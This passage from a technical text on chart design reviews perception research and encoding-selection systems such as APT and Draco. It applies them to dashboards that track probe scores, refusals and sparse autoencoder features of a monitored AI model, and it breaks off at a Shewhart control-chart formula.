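When someone compares two sizes, *k* cancels out and the perceived ratio is the true ratio raised to the power α. For length, α is close to 1, so a bar four times as long looks about four times as long. Lecture notes from the University of Auckland use an α of 0.7 for area, so a circle with four times the area looks only 4^0.7, or about 2.6, times as large. A circle with 10% more area looks about 7% larger, so small differences are harder to notice.

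In the running example, suppose a designer draws each feature as a circle whose area shows how many flagged responses it was active in. A feature with 40 responses will seem to have about 2.6 times as many as a feature with 10.

Cleveland and McGill note that the exponent changes with the wording of the instructions and from person to person. In *Revisiting Channel Effectiveness*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) showed 105 people single squares and asked how large each was as a percentage of the largest possible square. The best-fitting exponent was 0.424, at which a square with 25% of the largest square's area looks as if it has 56%.

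One possible reason is that people compare the sides of shapes instead of their areas. A square with four times the area has sides twice as long, so comparing sides would give an exponent of 0.5. Heer and Bostock found support for this in a second experiment with rectangles of various proportions, in which people did worst when both were squares. Lee and colleagues point out that their own data cannot distinguish this habit from a true compression of perceived area.

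Designers could in principle enlarge the bigger shapes to compensate, and Lee and colleagues offer their exponent as a practical value for this. Cleveland and McGill advised against such corrections because people differ, and the size of the correction does depend heavily on α. To make one circle look four times as large as another, a designer would need about 7 times the area if α is 0.7, but about 26 times if it is 0.424, whereas a bar needs no correction.

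### The smallest difference people notice

A monitoring engineer often needs to know only whether two values differ. The smallest difference that people can reliably detect is called the just-noticeable difference. According to Weber's law, it grows in proportion to the size of what they are comparing, so a difference that is obvious between two short bars can be invisible between two long ones.

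Cleveland and McGill used this law to explain why a frame makes bars easier to compare. Suppose two separate bars show 0.90 and 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their lengths differ by about 3%, which is hard to see. If each bar sits in a frame that marks the full scale, the empty parts are 0.10 and 0.07 long. The second is 30% shorter than the first, which is easy to see.

Ronald Rensink and Gideon Baldridge applied the same approach to correlation in scatterplots, and Lane Harrison and colleagues extended it to other charts. In Harrison's experiment, people saw two scatterplots side by side and chose the one with the higher correlation. The threshold is the difference in correlation at which people choose correctly 75% of the time, halfway between guessing and always being right. *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (Reda, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) recalculated the thresholds from Harrison's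 data. When the correlation was about 0.4, the threshold was about 0.1. It fell as the correlation rose, so people are better at telling apart two strong correlations than two weak ones.

If the correlation between response length and probe score rises from 0.40 yesterday to 0.45 today, an engineer comparing the two days' scatterplots will often misjudge which day had the stronger correlation. The display should print both coefficients, which software can compute exactly.

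McColeman, Yang and colleagues (2021) report in *Rethinking the Ranks of Visual Channels* that people in Harrison's results judged correlation most precisely from scatterplots and least precisely from line charts. This difference is hard to explain by ranking channels, because both charts show values by position.

### One value and the average of many

Cleveland and McGill asked people to compare two values at a time, but many questions about charts concern dozens of values. For these questions, colour can work as well as position or better. In one experiment that McColeman and colleagues review, people judged averages and spread best from a colour ramp that varied in both lightness and saturation, but position was better for finding the minimum, the maximum and the range. In another experiment, people read and compared single values quickly and accurately from position, but they compared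 averages equally well from colour and from position.

To read one value from a colour, a viewer has to match a shade to a legend, and small errors in matching become large errors in the number. Comparing the averages of two groups is easier because the viewer only has to see which patch is darker overall. Reda and colleagues cite extensive evidence that people can take in the average size, orientation or colour of many objects at once, often within 200 milliseconds. People don't get a similar overall impression of a jagged line's average height, which is probably why position loses its advantage for comparing averages.

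In the running example, a designer might show a week of hourly mean scores as 168 coloured cells, with one row per day. An engineer could see at a glance which day had the highest scores overall. A line chart would be better for finding the single highest hour or reading its score.

Cleveland and McGill had noticed something similar on a shaded map of American murder rates, where neighbouring states merged into regions. They considered this a poor way to simplify data because the regions depended on how the map was shaded. New England stood out as a group but the deep South did not, even though its rates were nearly as close together. Colour's strength with averages therefore depends on the scale that turns numbers into colours.

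### Sequential, diverging and rainbow scales

A heat map shows each value as the colour of a cell. Designers of activation heat maps choose mainly among three kinds of colour scale. A *sequential* scale runs from light to dark, usually in one hue, and suits values that start at zero, such as sparse autoencoder features. A *diverging* scale has a neutral colour in the middle and a different hue on each side. It suits the entries of an activation vector, which can be positive or negative. For example, white might stand for zero, blue for negative values and red for positive ones. A *rainbow* scale runs through many hues, such as from blue through green and yellow to red.

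People do not see equal steps along a scale as equal. Lee and colleagues showed people pairs of grey marks and asked whether they were the same. The difference people needed to tell the marks apart was nearly constant over most of the range but much smaller close to white. If this holds for tinted colours too, a diverging scale with white at zero will make weak activations easy to tell from none, but strong ones hard to tell from each other. Such a scale is acceptable for finding where a model is active at all, but unhelpful if the engineer cares about the extremes.

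People also read colour less accurately when two of its properties vary at once. When lightness varied at random, the error in people's estimates of saturation rose from about 15 points to about 22. If a display uses lightness to show a feature's strength and saturation to show the number of responses behind it, people are likely to misread the saturation.

Rainbow scales can help people spot differences between colour-coded maps, although visualisation researchers have long advised against them because hue has no natural order and people cannot reliably turn it back into numbers. Reda and colleagues describe an experiment in which people saw four maps of spatial data and picked out the one that differed from the rest. They did best with a rainbow scale and worst with a single-hue blue one, probably because a rainbow divides a smooth surface into bands of nameable colours whose shapes and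 sizes people can compare.

A second experiment using the same task found that the better scale depended on how the odd map differed from the others. People did better with the rainbow scale when the overall distribution of values differed, and with the single-hue scale when only a small local feature did. Other recent studies still find rainbow scales ineffective.

A sequential or diverging colour scale is a reasonable starting point for activation heat maps, because engineers are often looking for a small patch that should not be there. A rainbow scale may help them compare the overall pattern of two model versions, but it also creates edges that are not in the data. If yellow turns to orange at a probe score of 0.6, a drift from 0.59 to 0.61 can look like a sudden change, while a larger drift from 0.50 to 0.58 goes unnoticed.

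### The case against a fixed ranking

Cleveland and McGill knew that people rarely use charts to read exact numbers. They justified their ranking by assuming that channels people read accurately also make patterns easier to see. The results for averages show that this assumption is false for at least some patterns, and later researchers have tested the ranking on other tasks.

McColeman and colleagues showed 49 students two, four or eight marks for three quarters of a second, then had them redraw the marks from memory. Each display used one of six channels to show the values. The earlier ranking of channels did not hold even for two marks, and the new ranking changed with the number of marks. The number of marks affected performance far more than the choice of channel did. An average participant had a 99% probability of being more consistent with two marks than with eight. Participants also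 drew small values too large and large values too small.

This experiment tested memory, so it doesn't refute the 1984 results, which came from people who could see the chart while they judged it. It does apply to an engineer who looks at one panel, then turns to another and tries to recall the first. Giving her fewer values to remember would help her more than using a better visual channel.

Lee and colleagues tested more tasks in 2026, using single marks without axes or gridlines. People estimated values, and in another task they saw 20 marks for a tenth of a second and said whether one was different. They knew which channel to watch, and guessing would have been right half the time.

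| Channel | Typical error for one value, in % of the range | Correct answers about an odd mark |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 9 | 89% |
| Tilt | 9 | 83% |
| Length | 11 | 80% |
| Curvature | 12 | 86% |
| Saturation | 15 | 79% |
| Area | 19 | 92% |
| Luminance (lightness) | 21 | 77% |

Area ranks first for spotting an odd mark but near the bottom for estimating a value. Hue, which Lee and colleagues tested only for spotting, came second with 90%. A red mark can therefore be a good warning even though red shows numbers poorly. Tilt did as well as position, perhaps because a single line has no area or arc to compete with its angle, as a pie slice does. But when the marks also varied in size, errors for tilt rose from about 9% of the range to 27%, which is close to guessing.

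The comparison is somewhat biased towards position and length. People had a frame on the screen to help them judge these, but they saw the reference scale for colour only beforehand. They may therefore read a heat map with a legend next to it more accurately than the table suggests. In the spotting task, all the marks were identical except the one people had to find, which is rarely true of a real display.

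In 2022 Davis, Pu and colleagues repeated and extended Cleveland and McGill's comparison task, with a statistical model that estimates both individual and group performance. They argue that rankings describe an "average observer" and hide how much people differ. Suppose one engineer is off by 2 points with bars and 8 with pies, while two colleagues are each off by 5 with bars and 4 with pies. The average error is lower for bars (4 points) than for pies (5.3), but two of the three people read pies more accurately. If a display has only three regular users, a designer can test all of them.

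Reda and colleagues argue that no number of experiments will produce a reliable ranking of encodings. A designer chooses an encoding, but the viewer sees an image, which also depends on the data and on small details such as line thickness. For example, searching for an O among many Qs is slow, but becomes much easier when the letters are bold. In charts that show a proportion as a grid of icons, the arrangement of the icons accounts for most of the variation in people's estimates. Researchers could never run a separate experiment for every combination of encoding, task, data and detail. Zeng and Battle (2021), in *Are We There Yet?*, had already found repeated changes and contradictions in the guidelines.

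Reda and colleagues propose computer models of human vision that take the finished image as input. Their first model reduces a scatterplot to about 1,000 statistics on its edges and textures, and a simple classifier uses these to decide which of two plots has the higher correlation. Although they trained the classifier on the true correlations, not on human answers, its thresholds for telling correlations apart came close to people's average thresholds at all six levels of correlation tested, from 0.3 to 0.8.

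The objection is a strong argument against a single ranking for all purposes, but it does not overturn the narrower finding that people compare two values more accurately by position than by length. The vision model cannot replace experiments yet, because this test covered only one judgement, on plain scatterplots of 100 dots. To find out how well engineers read a particular heat map of activations, a designer still has to test it with engineers.

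## Choosing an encoding for a task

Designers can't test every possible chart with engineers, so they first narrow the choice with rules. They start from the task and the type of each attribute, remove the encodings that would misstate the data, and rank the rest by how well people read them. This procedure is easiest to see in programs that design charts automatically by the same steps, because a program needs every rule spelled out.

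An attribute can be nominal (names without an order, such as model versions), ordinal (ordered steps, such as days of the week) or quantitative. The type depends on what the values mean, not how the software stores them. In the running example, the 16,384 features are numbered, but a higher number doesn't mean more of anything, so the numbers are nominal. A program that guesses types from the stored data would misclassify them.

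### Removing encodings that misstate the data

*Automating the Design of Graphical Presentations of Relational Information* (Mackinlay, 1986) describes APT ("A Presentation Tool"), a program that designs charts from the contents of a database. Each candidate chart must first meet a criterion Mackinlay called expressiveness, which requires it to encode all the facts the user wants to show and only those facts.

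Mackinlay proved that if each mark stands for one item, a position on an axis cannot show two values for the same item, because a mark cannot be in two places. A chart with one point per hour therefore cannot show all 4,170 probe scores from a single hour. The designer can draw a point for each response, or plot only the hourly mean if that is the fact worth showing.

A chart can also suggest things that aren't true. In Mackinlay's example, a bar chart uses bar length to show the country where each car was made. People read a longer bar as more of something, so American cars seem to rank above the others. A chart with one dot per car, placed above the name of its country, avoids this because readers usually ignore the order of such labels.

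Line charts can also imply values that aren't in the data, so Mackinlay allows them only for continuous functions. He shows a month of ozone readings as separate points because some days are missing. If the operator's logging failed from 02:00 to 05:00, a line drawn across the gap would show three hours of scores that nobody recorded, so the display should break the line there.

Size and saturation are poor choices for nominal data because people see an order in them. Shape suits only nominal data, and hue can show ordinal data only within the parts of the spectrum that people see as ordered. Some of these rules may be too strict. Zeng and Battle cite an experiment by Chung and colleagues in which people could order shapes that differed in something countable, such as the number of spikes.

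### Ranking what is left

Mackinlay's other criterion is effectiveness, which he judged only by how accurately people read a chart, not by how quickly they read it or how little work it takes to draw. For quantitative data he used Cleveland and McGill's ranking of channels. He then extended the ranking to ordinal and nominal data, and said that nobody had verified the extension by experiment. Position ranks first for all three types, but colour ranks at the bottom for quantitative data and high for nominal data.

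His analysis of area shows why the data type matters. Someone who slightly misjudges an area that stands for a price reads a slightly wrong price. If the areas stand for days of the week, the same error makes them mistake Monday for Tuesday. He therefore thought area could safely show about three ordinal values, and he ranked it lower for ordinal data than for quantitative data.

The same channel is often the best choice for two attributes. Mackinlay's principle of importance ordering is to "encode more important information more effectively". Given the price, mileage, repair record and weight of some cars, APT first assigns price to vertical position. It then tries vertical position for mileage, but a point cannot have two heights, so it goes back and uses horizontal position. It uses colour for the repair record and size for the weight. On a monochrome screen the same search fails because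 five shades of grey are too hard to tell apart, so APT draws four bar charts side by side.

The viewer's task has little effect on APT's choice of encoding. An application can specify whether people need to identify individual cars. If they do, APT gives bar charts priority, because labels would clutter a scatterplot. APT also requires a bar chart to have fewer than 20 bars, so it would accept a chart of six hourly means but reject one of the 24 hourly means for a whole day.

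### A design scored by hand

Draco, a later system described in *Formalizing Visualization Design Knowledge as Constraints* (Moritz, Wang and colleagues, 2018), makes it easier to add rules about tasks. It represents design guidelines as two kinds of rule. A hard constraint rules out a chart, for example one that shows a quantitative attribute by shape. A soft constraint only adds a penalty, for example if time is not on the horizontal axis. A general-purpose solver then finds the permitted chart with the lowest total penalty.

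One version, Draco-APT, reproduces Mackinlay's preferences with penalties simple enough to add up on paper. For a quantitative attribute, the penalty is 1 for position, 2 for size and 3 for colour. For a nominal attribute, it is 1 for position, 2 for colour, 3 for shape and 4 for size.

Suppose an engineer wants to look at individual responses. The probe score matters most to her, then the length of the response, then whether the model refused. Score and length are quantitative, and refusal is nominal. This rules out any design that shows the score by shape. Four of the remaining designs compare as follows.

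| Design | Probe score | Length | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | vertical position, 1 | horizontal position, 1 | colour, 2 | 4 |
| B | vertical position, 1 | size, 2 | horizontal position, 1 | 4 |
| C | size, 2 | vertical position, 1 | horizontal position, 1 | 4 |
| D | colour, 3 | vertical position, 1 | horizontal position, 1 | 5 |

Three designs have the same total penalty. Draco-APT breaks the tie by comparing the penalties for the most important attribute first. This rules out design C, which has a penalty of 2 for the probe score, while A and B have 1. Design A then beats B because its penalty for length is lower. Design A is an ordinary scatterplot of score against length, with refused responses in another colour. Swapping its axes doesn't change the penalties, so the solver would return both versions as equally good.

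Other versions of Draco add everything into one number:

cost = Σ *w*ᵢ · *n*ᵢ

Here *n*ᵢ is the number of times the chart breaks soft constraint *i*, and *w*ᵢ is that constraint's weight. The task can now change the result. Zeng and Battle wrote a Draco rule that favours colour when the task is to work with averages. For a week of hourly means, position would have a cost of 1 and colour a cost of 3 under the costs above. If the new rule lowered colour's cost by 3 (an invented figure), colour would have a cost of 0 and Draco would choose it, but only for that task.

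Draco's ranking of charts therefore depends heavily on the weights. Experts can set them by hand, or Draco can learn them from experiments in which people did better with one chart than with another. For each such pair, the software counts how often each chart breaks each constraint and subtracts one chart's counts from the other's. It then looks for weights that give the better chart the lower weighted total in as many pairs as possible, with a penalty for large weights.

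The available checks on Draco are encouraging but limited. *Draco 2* (2023), which describes a rebuilt Draco, compared the old and new systems on 100 pairs of charts that people had already used in an experiment. Both systems ranked the same chart higher in 86 pairs. In the other 14, the new system chose the chart that people had done better with. The 86 agreements are weak evidence that those choices were right, since the systems share many rules and could share mistakes. The paper also warns that slight changes to the weights can lead to very different results.

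Draco also works from a description of the chart rather than the finished picture, so it gives Design A the same score with 40 responses as with 4,170, even though many of the 4,170 points would overlap. Moritz and colleagues suggest using another program to re-rank the best candidates by such details. They also note that choosing each chart separately can make a screen inconsistent, for example when the same colours stand for model versions in one panel and refusals in the next. For now, a designer has to check for both problems by eye.

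### Five chart types and ten tasks

*Task-Based Effectiveness of Basic Visualizations* (Saket, Endert and Demiralp, 2017) tested whole charts on all ten low-level tasks from Amar and colleagues' list. It compared tables, line charts, bar charts, scatterplots and pie charts, using data about cars and films. Of the 203 people recruited on Mechanical Turk, 180 finished.

Each person did only one kind of task, with 18 people per task. They answered six questions with each chart type, three about cars and three about films, for a total of 108 answers per combination of task and chart. They then ranked the chart types by preference. The researchers had calculated that they needed at least 160 people to detect a large effect, so the experiment could easily have missed smaller ones.

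Bar charts were the fastest and most accurate overall, and line charts the slowest and least accurate, but the ranking changed with the task. These are the significant differences for the four tasks closest to monitoring.

| Task | Example question | Accuracy | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find anomalies | Which genre of films has an abnormal length? | Scatterplots better than line charts | Bar charts faster than line charts and tables |
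| Correlate | Is there a strong correlation between average budget and rating? | Line charts and scatterplots better than the rest; bar charts better than pie charts and tables | Line charts, bar charts and scatterplots faster than the rest |
| Cluster | How many different genres does the chart show? | Pie and bar charts better than the rest | Pie and bar charts faster than line charts and tables |
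| Retrieve value | What is the horsepower of a given car? | Bar charts, tables and pie charts better than line charts | Tables, pie charts and bar charts faster than the other two |

On four of the other tasks (filtering, finding extremes, determining a range and characterising a distribution), accuracy did not differ significantly between chart types. Participants found extremes faster with bar charts than with tables or pie charts. They worked out a sum or an average faster with tables than with bar charts, line charts or scatterplots, probably because tables print the numbers. The pie charts also had values printed beside their slices, which may partly explain why they did well.

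Saket and colleagues drew five guidelines from the results, taking speed, accuracy and preference together:

1. Use bar charts to find clusters.
2. Use line charts to find correlations.
3. Use scatterplots to find anomalies.
4. Avoid line charts when readers need the precise value of one data point.
5. Avoid tables and pie charts for correlations.

They also trained a decision tree on the answers. A decision tree is a branching series of simple questions, such as whether the task is to find a correlation, and each path through it ends in a recommendation. Their prototype, Kopol, uses the tree to rank chart types for a given task and type of data. Moritz and colleagues used the same experiment as one of two sources for learning Draco's weights.

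### Why the guidelines don't transfer directly

A recommender that matches guidelines to tasks by name can give bad advice, as the guideline on clusters shows. The people in the experiment counted the categories in a chart. Bars and coloured slices are easy to count, so the result makes sense, but nobody had to discover groups in the data. An engineer who wants to know whether activation vectors form clusters is looking for unlabelled groups that may not exist. The guideline doesn't cover that task, but a tool like Kopol would recommend a bar chart because both tasks are called "cluster".

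The distribution task has a similar gap. One question was what percentage of film genres had average takings above 10 million, which people can answer by counting bars above a line. Participants never had to judge the shape of a distribution, and the experiment included no histograms.

For anomalies, the researchers planted odd values that were obvious once noticed, such as films with a length of zero or less. A monitoring engineer rarely sees impossible values and is more likely to see something like a refusal rate of 4% in an hour when 2% would be normal. The evidence for scatterplots is also weaker than the guideline suggests, since they were significantly more accurate than line charts only, and bar charts were about as accurate as scatterplots.

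The experiment's advice to use line charts for correlations was based on preference. Line charts and scatterplots were both accurate and fast, but people liked line charts better. However, each chart in the experiment showed one average per category, so a line could connect the averages. Many individual responses have the same length but different probe scores, so score is not a function of length. By Mackinlay's criterion, a line chart cannot express that relationship, so the engineer needs a scatterplot.

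The poor overall result for line charts needs careful interpretation for the same reason. Some of the charts connected unordered categories, such as car makers, which Mackinlay's rules would have excluded. Saket and colleagues think the spacing of the axis labels also hurt line charts, because people had to estimate values between the labels. The experiment used only static charts, whereas on a live display the engineer can point at the line and read the exact number.

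Every chart in the study had between 5 and 34 marks. In pilot tests with more than 50 marks, people made more errors, sometimes took over two minutes and sometimes gave up. A day of hourly means has 24 values, which is within that range, but a week has 168, and a scatterplot of one hour's responses would have 4,170 points.

### When the data change the ranking

The best encoding for a task can depend on the data. In *Assessing Effects of Task and Data Distribution on the Effectiveness of Visual Encodings*, Kim and Heer (2018) compared twelve designs that each used three channels, on tasks about single values and tasks about whole sets. They also varied the number of values and their entropy, a measure of how evenly the values are spread. According to Zeng and Battle's summary, colour was better than size for judging averages in scatterplots, but performance varied considerably with both properties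 of the data.

In a normal hour, nearly all probe scores may lie close to 0.05. Their entropy would then be low, and a chart that people read well when values are evenly spread may work badly. Designers should test encodings on hours of recorded scores, including at least one hour in which something went wrong.

Quadri and Rosen report that when scatterplots showed an extra attribute, people retrieved values more slowly but more accurately if it was shown by size rather than colour. The better choice therefore depends on how much time the engineer has.

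Zeng and Battle collected 59 papers of this kind so that chart-recommending software could use them all. They found that existing systems generally relied on at most three perception studies. They recorded each paper's designs, tasks and rankings in a common format, which made the contradictions easy to see.

Studies disagree about how people misjudge the average height of a set of bars. Godau and colleagues found that people underestimate it, though they judge the average position of points without bias. Xiong and colleagues found that people overestimate the average for bars and underestimate it for lines. Ceja and colleagues later offered an explanation: wide bars look taller than they are, tall thin bars look shorter, and square ones show no consistent bias. If they are right, resizing a panel could change how high its scores seem, because it changes the proportions of the bars.

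Most studies in the collection favour bar charts over pie charts, but one by Redmond found pie charts more accurate for retrieving values. Harrison and colleagues fitted their results on correlation to Weber's law, but Matthew Kay and Jeffrey Heer reanalysed the data and found that the law did not fit well. Zeng and Battle conclude that the field should treat its findings as hypotheses until repeated experiments agree. They also found little research on ordinal data.

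The collection is still useful for monitoring because it includes experiments on time series. In one of them, Albers and colleagues found that colour was better than position both for finding anomalies and for comparing averages. This counts against the guideline "to find anomalies in an hourly series, draw a line chart", although one experiment is not enough to reject it. A designer with enough space can put a strip of coloured cells above the line chart, so that the strip draws attention to an unusual hour and the line shows its value.

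Other experiments in the collection are relevant to displays that compare this hour's values with yesterday's. Two groups found that people compare changing values better when the chart draws the differences. They recommend drawing these over the original bars, because a chart of differences alone hides how large the values were.

### Whether the chart type changes a decision

Engineers read charts to make decisions, and a more readable chart does not necessarily change the decision. Li, Kahng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Perception to Decision* with visitors to CSRankings, a website that ranks computer science departments. Each person saw one invented professor's publications as a bar chart or a pie chart. The professor had 10 or 48 papers, in two or six research areas. People then rated the professor on scales from 0 to 6, including how much they would want to work with him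 or her. The researchers received 1,053 responses, of which 212 were complete.

Productivity mattered more than breadth whether people saw bar charts or pie charts. Its correlation with willingness to work with the professor was 0.62 for bars and 0.47 for pies, a difference that was not significant. For breadth, the correlations were 0.16 and 0.11. The researchers had expected bars to draw attention to the number of papers, and so give productivity more weight, and pies to do the same for the mix of areas and breadth.

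Li and colleagues also measured how far the ratings from one chart would have to shift to match those from the other, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The values were between 0.02 and 0.06. Some differences were statistically significant, but all were small.

The result is a good reason not to expect much from changing the chart type alone, but it is weaker evidence that chart type makes no difference to decisions. With four profiles and two charts, only about 26 people saw each combination, and the gap between 0.62 and 0.47 might have been significant in a larger sample. The charts showed at most six numbers, which people could take in with either chart. The task also had no correct answer, so the study could not measure whether one chart led to better decisions. An engineer deciding whether to wake the safety team can make the wrong choice, and a chart that hides 40 unusual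 responses could well lead her to it.

### Encodings for the running example

For comparing this hour's probe scores with those from the same hour yesterday, the procedure leads to a pair of histograms, since the task concerns the spread of a quantitative attribute. But a histogram can be expressive and still hide a rise in high scores. Suppose that 3,900 of the 4,170 scores fall in the lowest of 20 bands. In a chart 200 pixels high, a bar for 40 responses in the top band would be two pixels high. Plotting the difference between the two histograms wouldn't help much, because the count in the lowest band can easily change by 80 or more from day to day by chance. The display should show the count of scores above 0.9 separately, where a rise from 2 to 42 is obvious.

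The table applies the procedure to signals that have a single value per response or per hour, and leaves out activation vectors, which have thousands of values. "Strong" means several experiments agree under conditions close to those of the display. "Moderate" means experiments support the choice but used rather different data or charts. "Weak" means the only support is an argument, or one experiment under conditions far from those of the display.

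| Question | Low-level task | Encoding | Reason | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What was the mean probe score between 03:00 and 04:00? | Retrieve value | Number printed in a table | Nobody has to estimate it | Strong |
| Which model version refuses more often? | Compute derived value, then compare | Bars on a common baseline, with the rates printed | People compare two values best by position | Strong |
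| Which hour this week had the highest mean score? | Find extremum | Line chart, with the peak labelled | Position works better than colour for extremes | Moderate |
| Which day had the highest scores overall? | Compute derived value, then compare | Coloured cells, one row per day | People compare averages well from colour | Moderate |
| Has the refusal rate been rising this week? | Correlate (with time) | Line chart, broken where data are missing | Lines make trends easy to see | Moderate |
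| Do longer responses get higher probe scores? | Correlate | Scatterplot of a sample of responses, with the coefficient printed | One length can go with many scores, and a sample limits overlap | Moderate |
| Was any hour this week unusual? | Find anomalies | Coloured cells above a line chart | Colour draws attention to the hour and the line shows its value | Weak |
| In which of today's hours was the refusal rate out of line with the mean score? | Find anomalies | Scatterplot with one labelled point per hour | An odd hour lies apart from the others | Weak |
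| Have probe scores shifted since the same hour yesterday? | Characterise distribution, then compare | Two histograms with the same bands, and a separate count of scores above 0.9 | The histograms show the overall shape, and the count shows a small group of high scores | Weak |
| Do probe scores fall into separate groups? | Cluster | Histogram | Groups appear as separate peaks | Weak |

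## Showing many signals over time and setting alarms

Each encoding in the last table shows one or two signals, but the operator in the running example records 16,384 feature values for every response. No engineer can look at that many line charts every hour. A designer can fit more signals on the screen, have software monitor the signals and raise alarms, or do both.

### Line charts, small multiples and horizon graphs

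The simplest way to show several time series is to draw them as lines on the same axes. The alternative is small multiples, where each series gets its own small chart and all the charts use the same scales. In *Graphical Perception of Multiple Time Series*, Javed, McDonnel and Elmqvist compared the two designs in a study of 16 students, who saw two, four or eight series at a time.

The better layout depended on the task. People were faster with shared axes when finding the highest series at a single moment, such as the most active of eight features at 03:00. They were faster with separate charts when comparing two series at different times, probably because they didn't have to follow each line through overlapping ones. Both layouts worked well for finding the series that rose most over the whole period. The layout made no significant difference to accuracy, but people made more mistakes as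 the number of series grew.

Small multiples take up a lot of height. A horizon graph saves height by folding the chart. Software fills the area between the line and a baseline, using blue above the baseline and red below. It flips the red areas upwards so that they share space with the blue ones. It then cuts the chart into horizontal bands and overlays them, with darker colours for bands further from the baseline. With two bands, the chart needs a quarter of its original height. If each band covers 50 units, a value of 70 appears as a full light band with a dark band drawn over it to 40% of the height.

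*Sizing the Horizon* (Heer, Kong and Agrawala, 2009) measured how well people read horizon graphs. In the first experiment, 18 students compared a point on one graph with a point on another and estimated the difference on a scale from −100 to 100. They were off by about 4 units with two or three bands and by 5.6 with four. Going from two bands to three added 2.9 seconds to each estimate, and a fourth band added another 1.9.

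In the second experiment, 30 students used charts that were 48, 24, 12 or 6 pixels tall. Flipping the negative values did not make them slower or less accurate. They took about two seconds longer with two-band graphs than with line charts, but were about as accurate as with the other charts at 12 pixels and more accurate at 6. Heer and colleagues explain this by a chart's unfolded height. Each halving of that height below 24 pixels added about 4 units of error, and a two-band graph 6 pixels tall still unfolds to 24. They recommend 24 pixels for a line chart and 6 or 12 for a two-band horizon graph.

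At these heights, one column on a screen 1,080 pixels tall can hold 45 line charts or 180 horizon graphs. The charts in the experiment were 500 pixels wide, so three columns would fit, for a total of 135 line charts or 540 horizon graphs. Showing all 16,384 features as horizon graphs would take 31 screens. Feature values are never negative, so flipping negative values saves no space unless the designer plots each feature's difference from its normal value for that hour. Red would then show features that are less active than usual.

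Heer and colleagues told people which two points to compare, but an engineer scanning a screen has to find the unusual point herself. Javed and colleagues tested a closer task, asking people which series was highest at a given moment, and people were slower with horizon graphs than with any other chart tested. Horizon graphs are therefore better for showing a short list of signals that software has already picked than for showing every signal at once.

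Feature counts can also differ by several powers of ten, so the small ones look flat on a shared scale. In *Reclaiming the Horizon* (2023), Braun, Borgo and colleagues designed line charts and horizon graphs for such data.

### Heat maps

A heat map needs even less height, because each series is a row of coloured cells as little as two pixels tall. It suits questions about whole periods, because people compare averages well from colour, as Correll, Albers and colleagues found in *Comparing Averages in Time Series Data*.

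Albers, Correll and Gleicher (2014) tested eight designs on six judgements in *Task-Driven Evaluation of Aggregation in Time Series Visualization*. The results followed the pattern described earlier, with colour suiting averages, spread and outliers, and position suiting extremes and ranges. They had used earlier perception research to predict how well each design would support each judgement, and a crowdsourced experiment confirmed the predictions, which is more convincing than a ranking drawn up after seeing the data. Some of the designs also drew a statistic directly, such as a moving average. If a designer knows that engineers will need the daily average, software should compute and draw it rather than leave them to estimate it from colour or position.

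Colour works less well than lines for showing trends. *Evaluation of Alternative Glyph Designs for Time Series Data*, by Fuchs, Fischer and colleagues, reports an experiment in which people searched many tiny charts for the one with the steepest fall. They were more accurate with lines than with coloured strips.

| Chart | Series on one screen | Suits | Does not suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines on shared axes | About 8 | Comparing series at one moment | Following one series among many |
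| Small multiples, 24 pixels tall | 135 | Trends, comparing different times | Comparing charts that are far apart |
| Two-band horizon graphs, 6 pixels tall | 540 | Reading values in very little height | Quick scanning |
| Heat map, 2 pixels per row | All 16,384, for one day | Averages, unusual periods | Exact values, trends |

### Fitting 16,384 features on one screen

One day of hourly values for all 16,384 features makes 16,384 × 24 = 393,216 cells. A screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels has 2,073,600 pixels, or about five per cell, so cells of two by two pixels would fit. The screen has room for 540 rows of that height. With one feature per row, the features would fill 31 strips side by side, each 48 pixels wide.

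On a 24-inch screen, each cell would be about half a millimetre across, with no room for feature labels. At one second per row, an engineer would need more than four and a half hours to read the whole display, and four new columns of data would arrive in that time.

The order of the rows affects what the engineer notices. Suppose 30 related features become more active at 03:00. If the rows follow the features' arbitrary numbering, the change appears as 30 specks scattered over the screen. If software has placed features that usually rise and fall together in neighbouring rows, the same change appears as a streak 60 pixels tall. Sorting by the size of the latest change would also bring these features together at the top, but the rows would move every hour, so the engineer could not learn where each feature is.

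The designer could also merge rows to make larger cells. Stack Overflow's *Stop aggregating away the signal in your data* (2022) points out that every such summary requires deciding which aspects of the data to drop. If each cell shows the average of 16 features, and one of them rises by three standard deviations, the cell changes by less than 0.2 standard deviations. Showing the highest of the 16 would preserve the rise, but the highest of 16 normal readings is typically about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, so the whole map would look darker and the rise would stand out less.

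### A design study of energy data

Some managers who oversee dozens or hundreds of buildings have a similar problem with energy use. Brehmer, Ng and colleagues redesigned a program for them in *Matches, Mismatches, and Methods*. They interviewed nine people, identified three tasks and then showed some of the interviewees charts of their own buildings' data. The table pairs each task with a similar question from the running example.

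| Task | Monitoring question | Good match | Possible match | Poor match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overview of all buildings | Did any features stand out this week? | Heat map next to box plots | Heat map alone, calendar heat map, ranks with bars | Small-multiple bar charts, ranks alone, geographical map |
| Drill down to a group | Are the features about cyberattacks more active than last month? | Small-multiple line or bar charts | | Small-multiple box plots |
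| Roll up, comparing a part with its group | What share of refusals comes from each model version? | Stacked area or bar charts | | |

A heat map alone was only a possible match for the overview because each cell showed an average or a sum, which hides extremes. Adding one box plot per building solved this by showing the median, quartiles and range of the values. A grid of box plots was a poor match because most of the workers didn't know how to read them and had to compare several positions in each. The geographical map failed because the workers already knew where their buildings were.

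The workers were used to seeing raw measurements as lines and totals as bars, so Brehmer and colleagues avoided lines for totals and averages. The workers also distrusted values predicted by statistical models and preferred comparisons with past years. Engineers monitoring an AI model might similarly trust a comparison with the same hour last week more than a forecast.

The evidence is qualitative, comes from a small group, and includes no measurements of speed or accuracy. But the company adopted several of the designs, and the workers judged them on real data from their own jobs, which is rare in laboratory experiments.

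The interviews also show how people avoid watching a screen. According to the 2015 slides by Brehmer and colleagues, an engineer responsible for about 100 university buildings relied on a daily email digest and spent three or four hours a week following up on it. Two others looked up a CUSUM, a running total that statisticians also use to decide when to raise an alarm.

### Three control charts

A control chart plots a signal with control limits, which are thresholds set from the signal's normal variation. Walter Shewhart developed the first one in the 1920s for factory production. The operator estimates the signal's mean μ and standard deviation σ from hours when nothing was wrong, and software compares each new value *x*ₜ with them.

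A **Shewhart chart** uses only the latest value. It raises an alarm if

|*x*ₜ − μ| > 3σ

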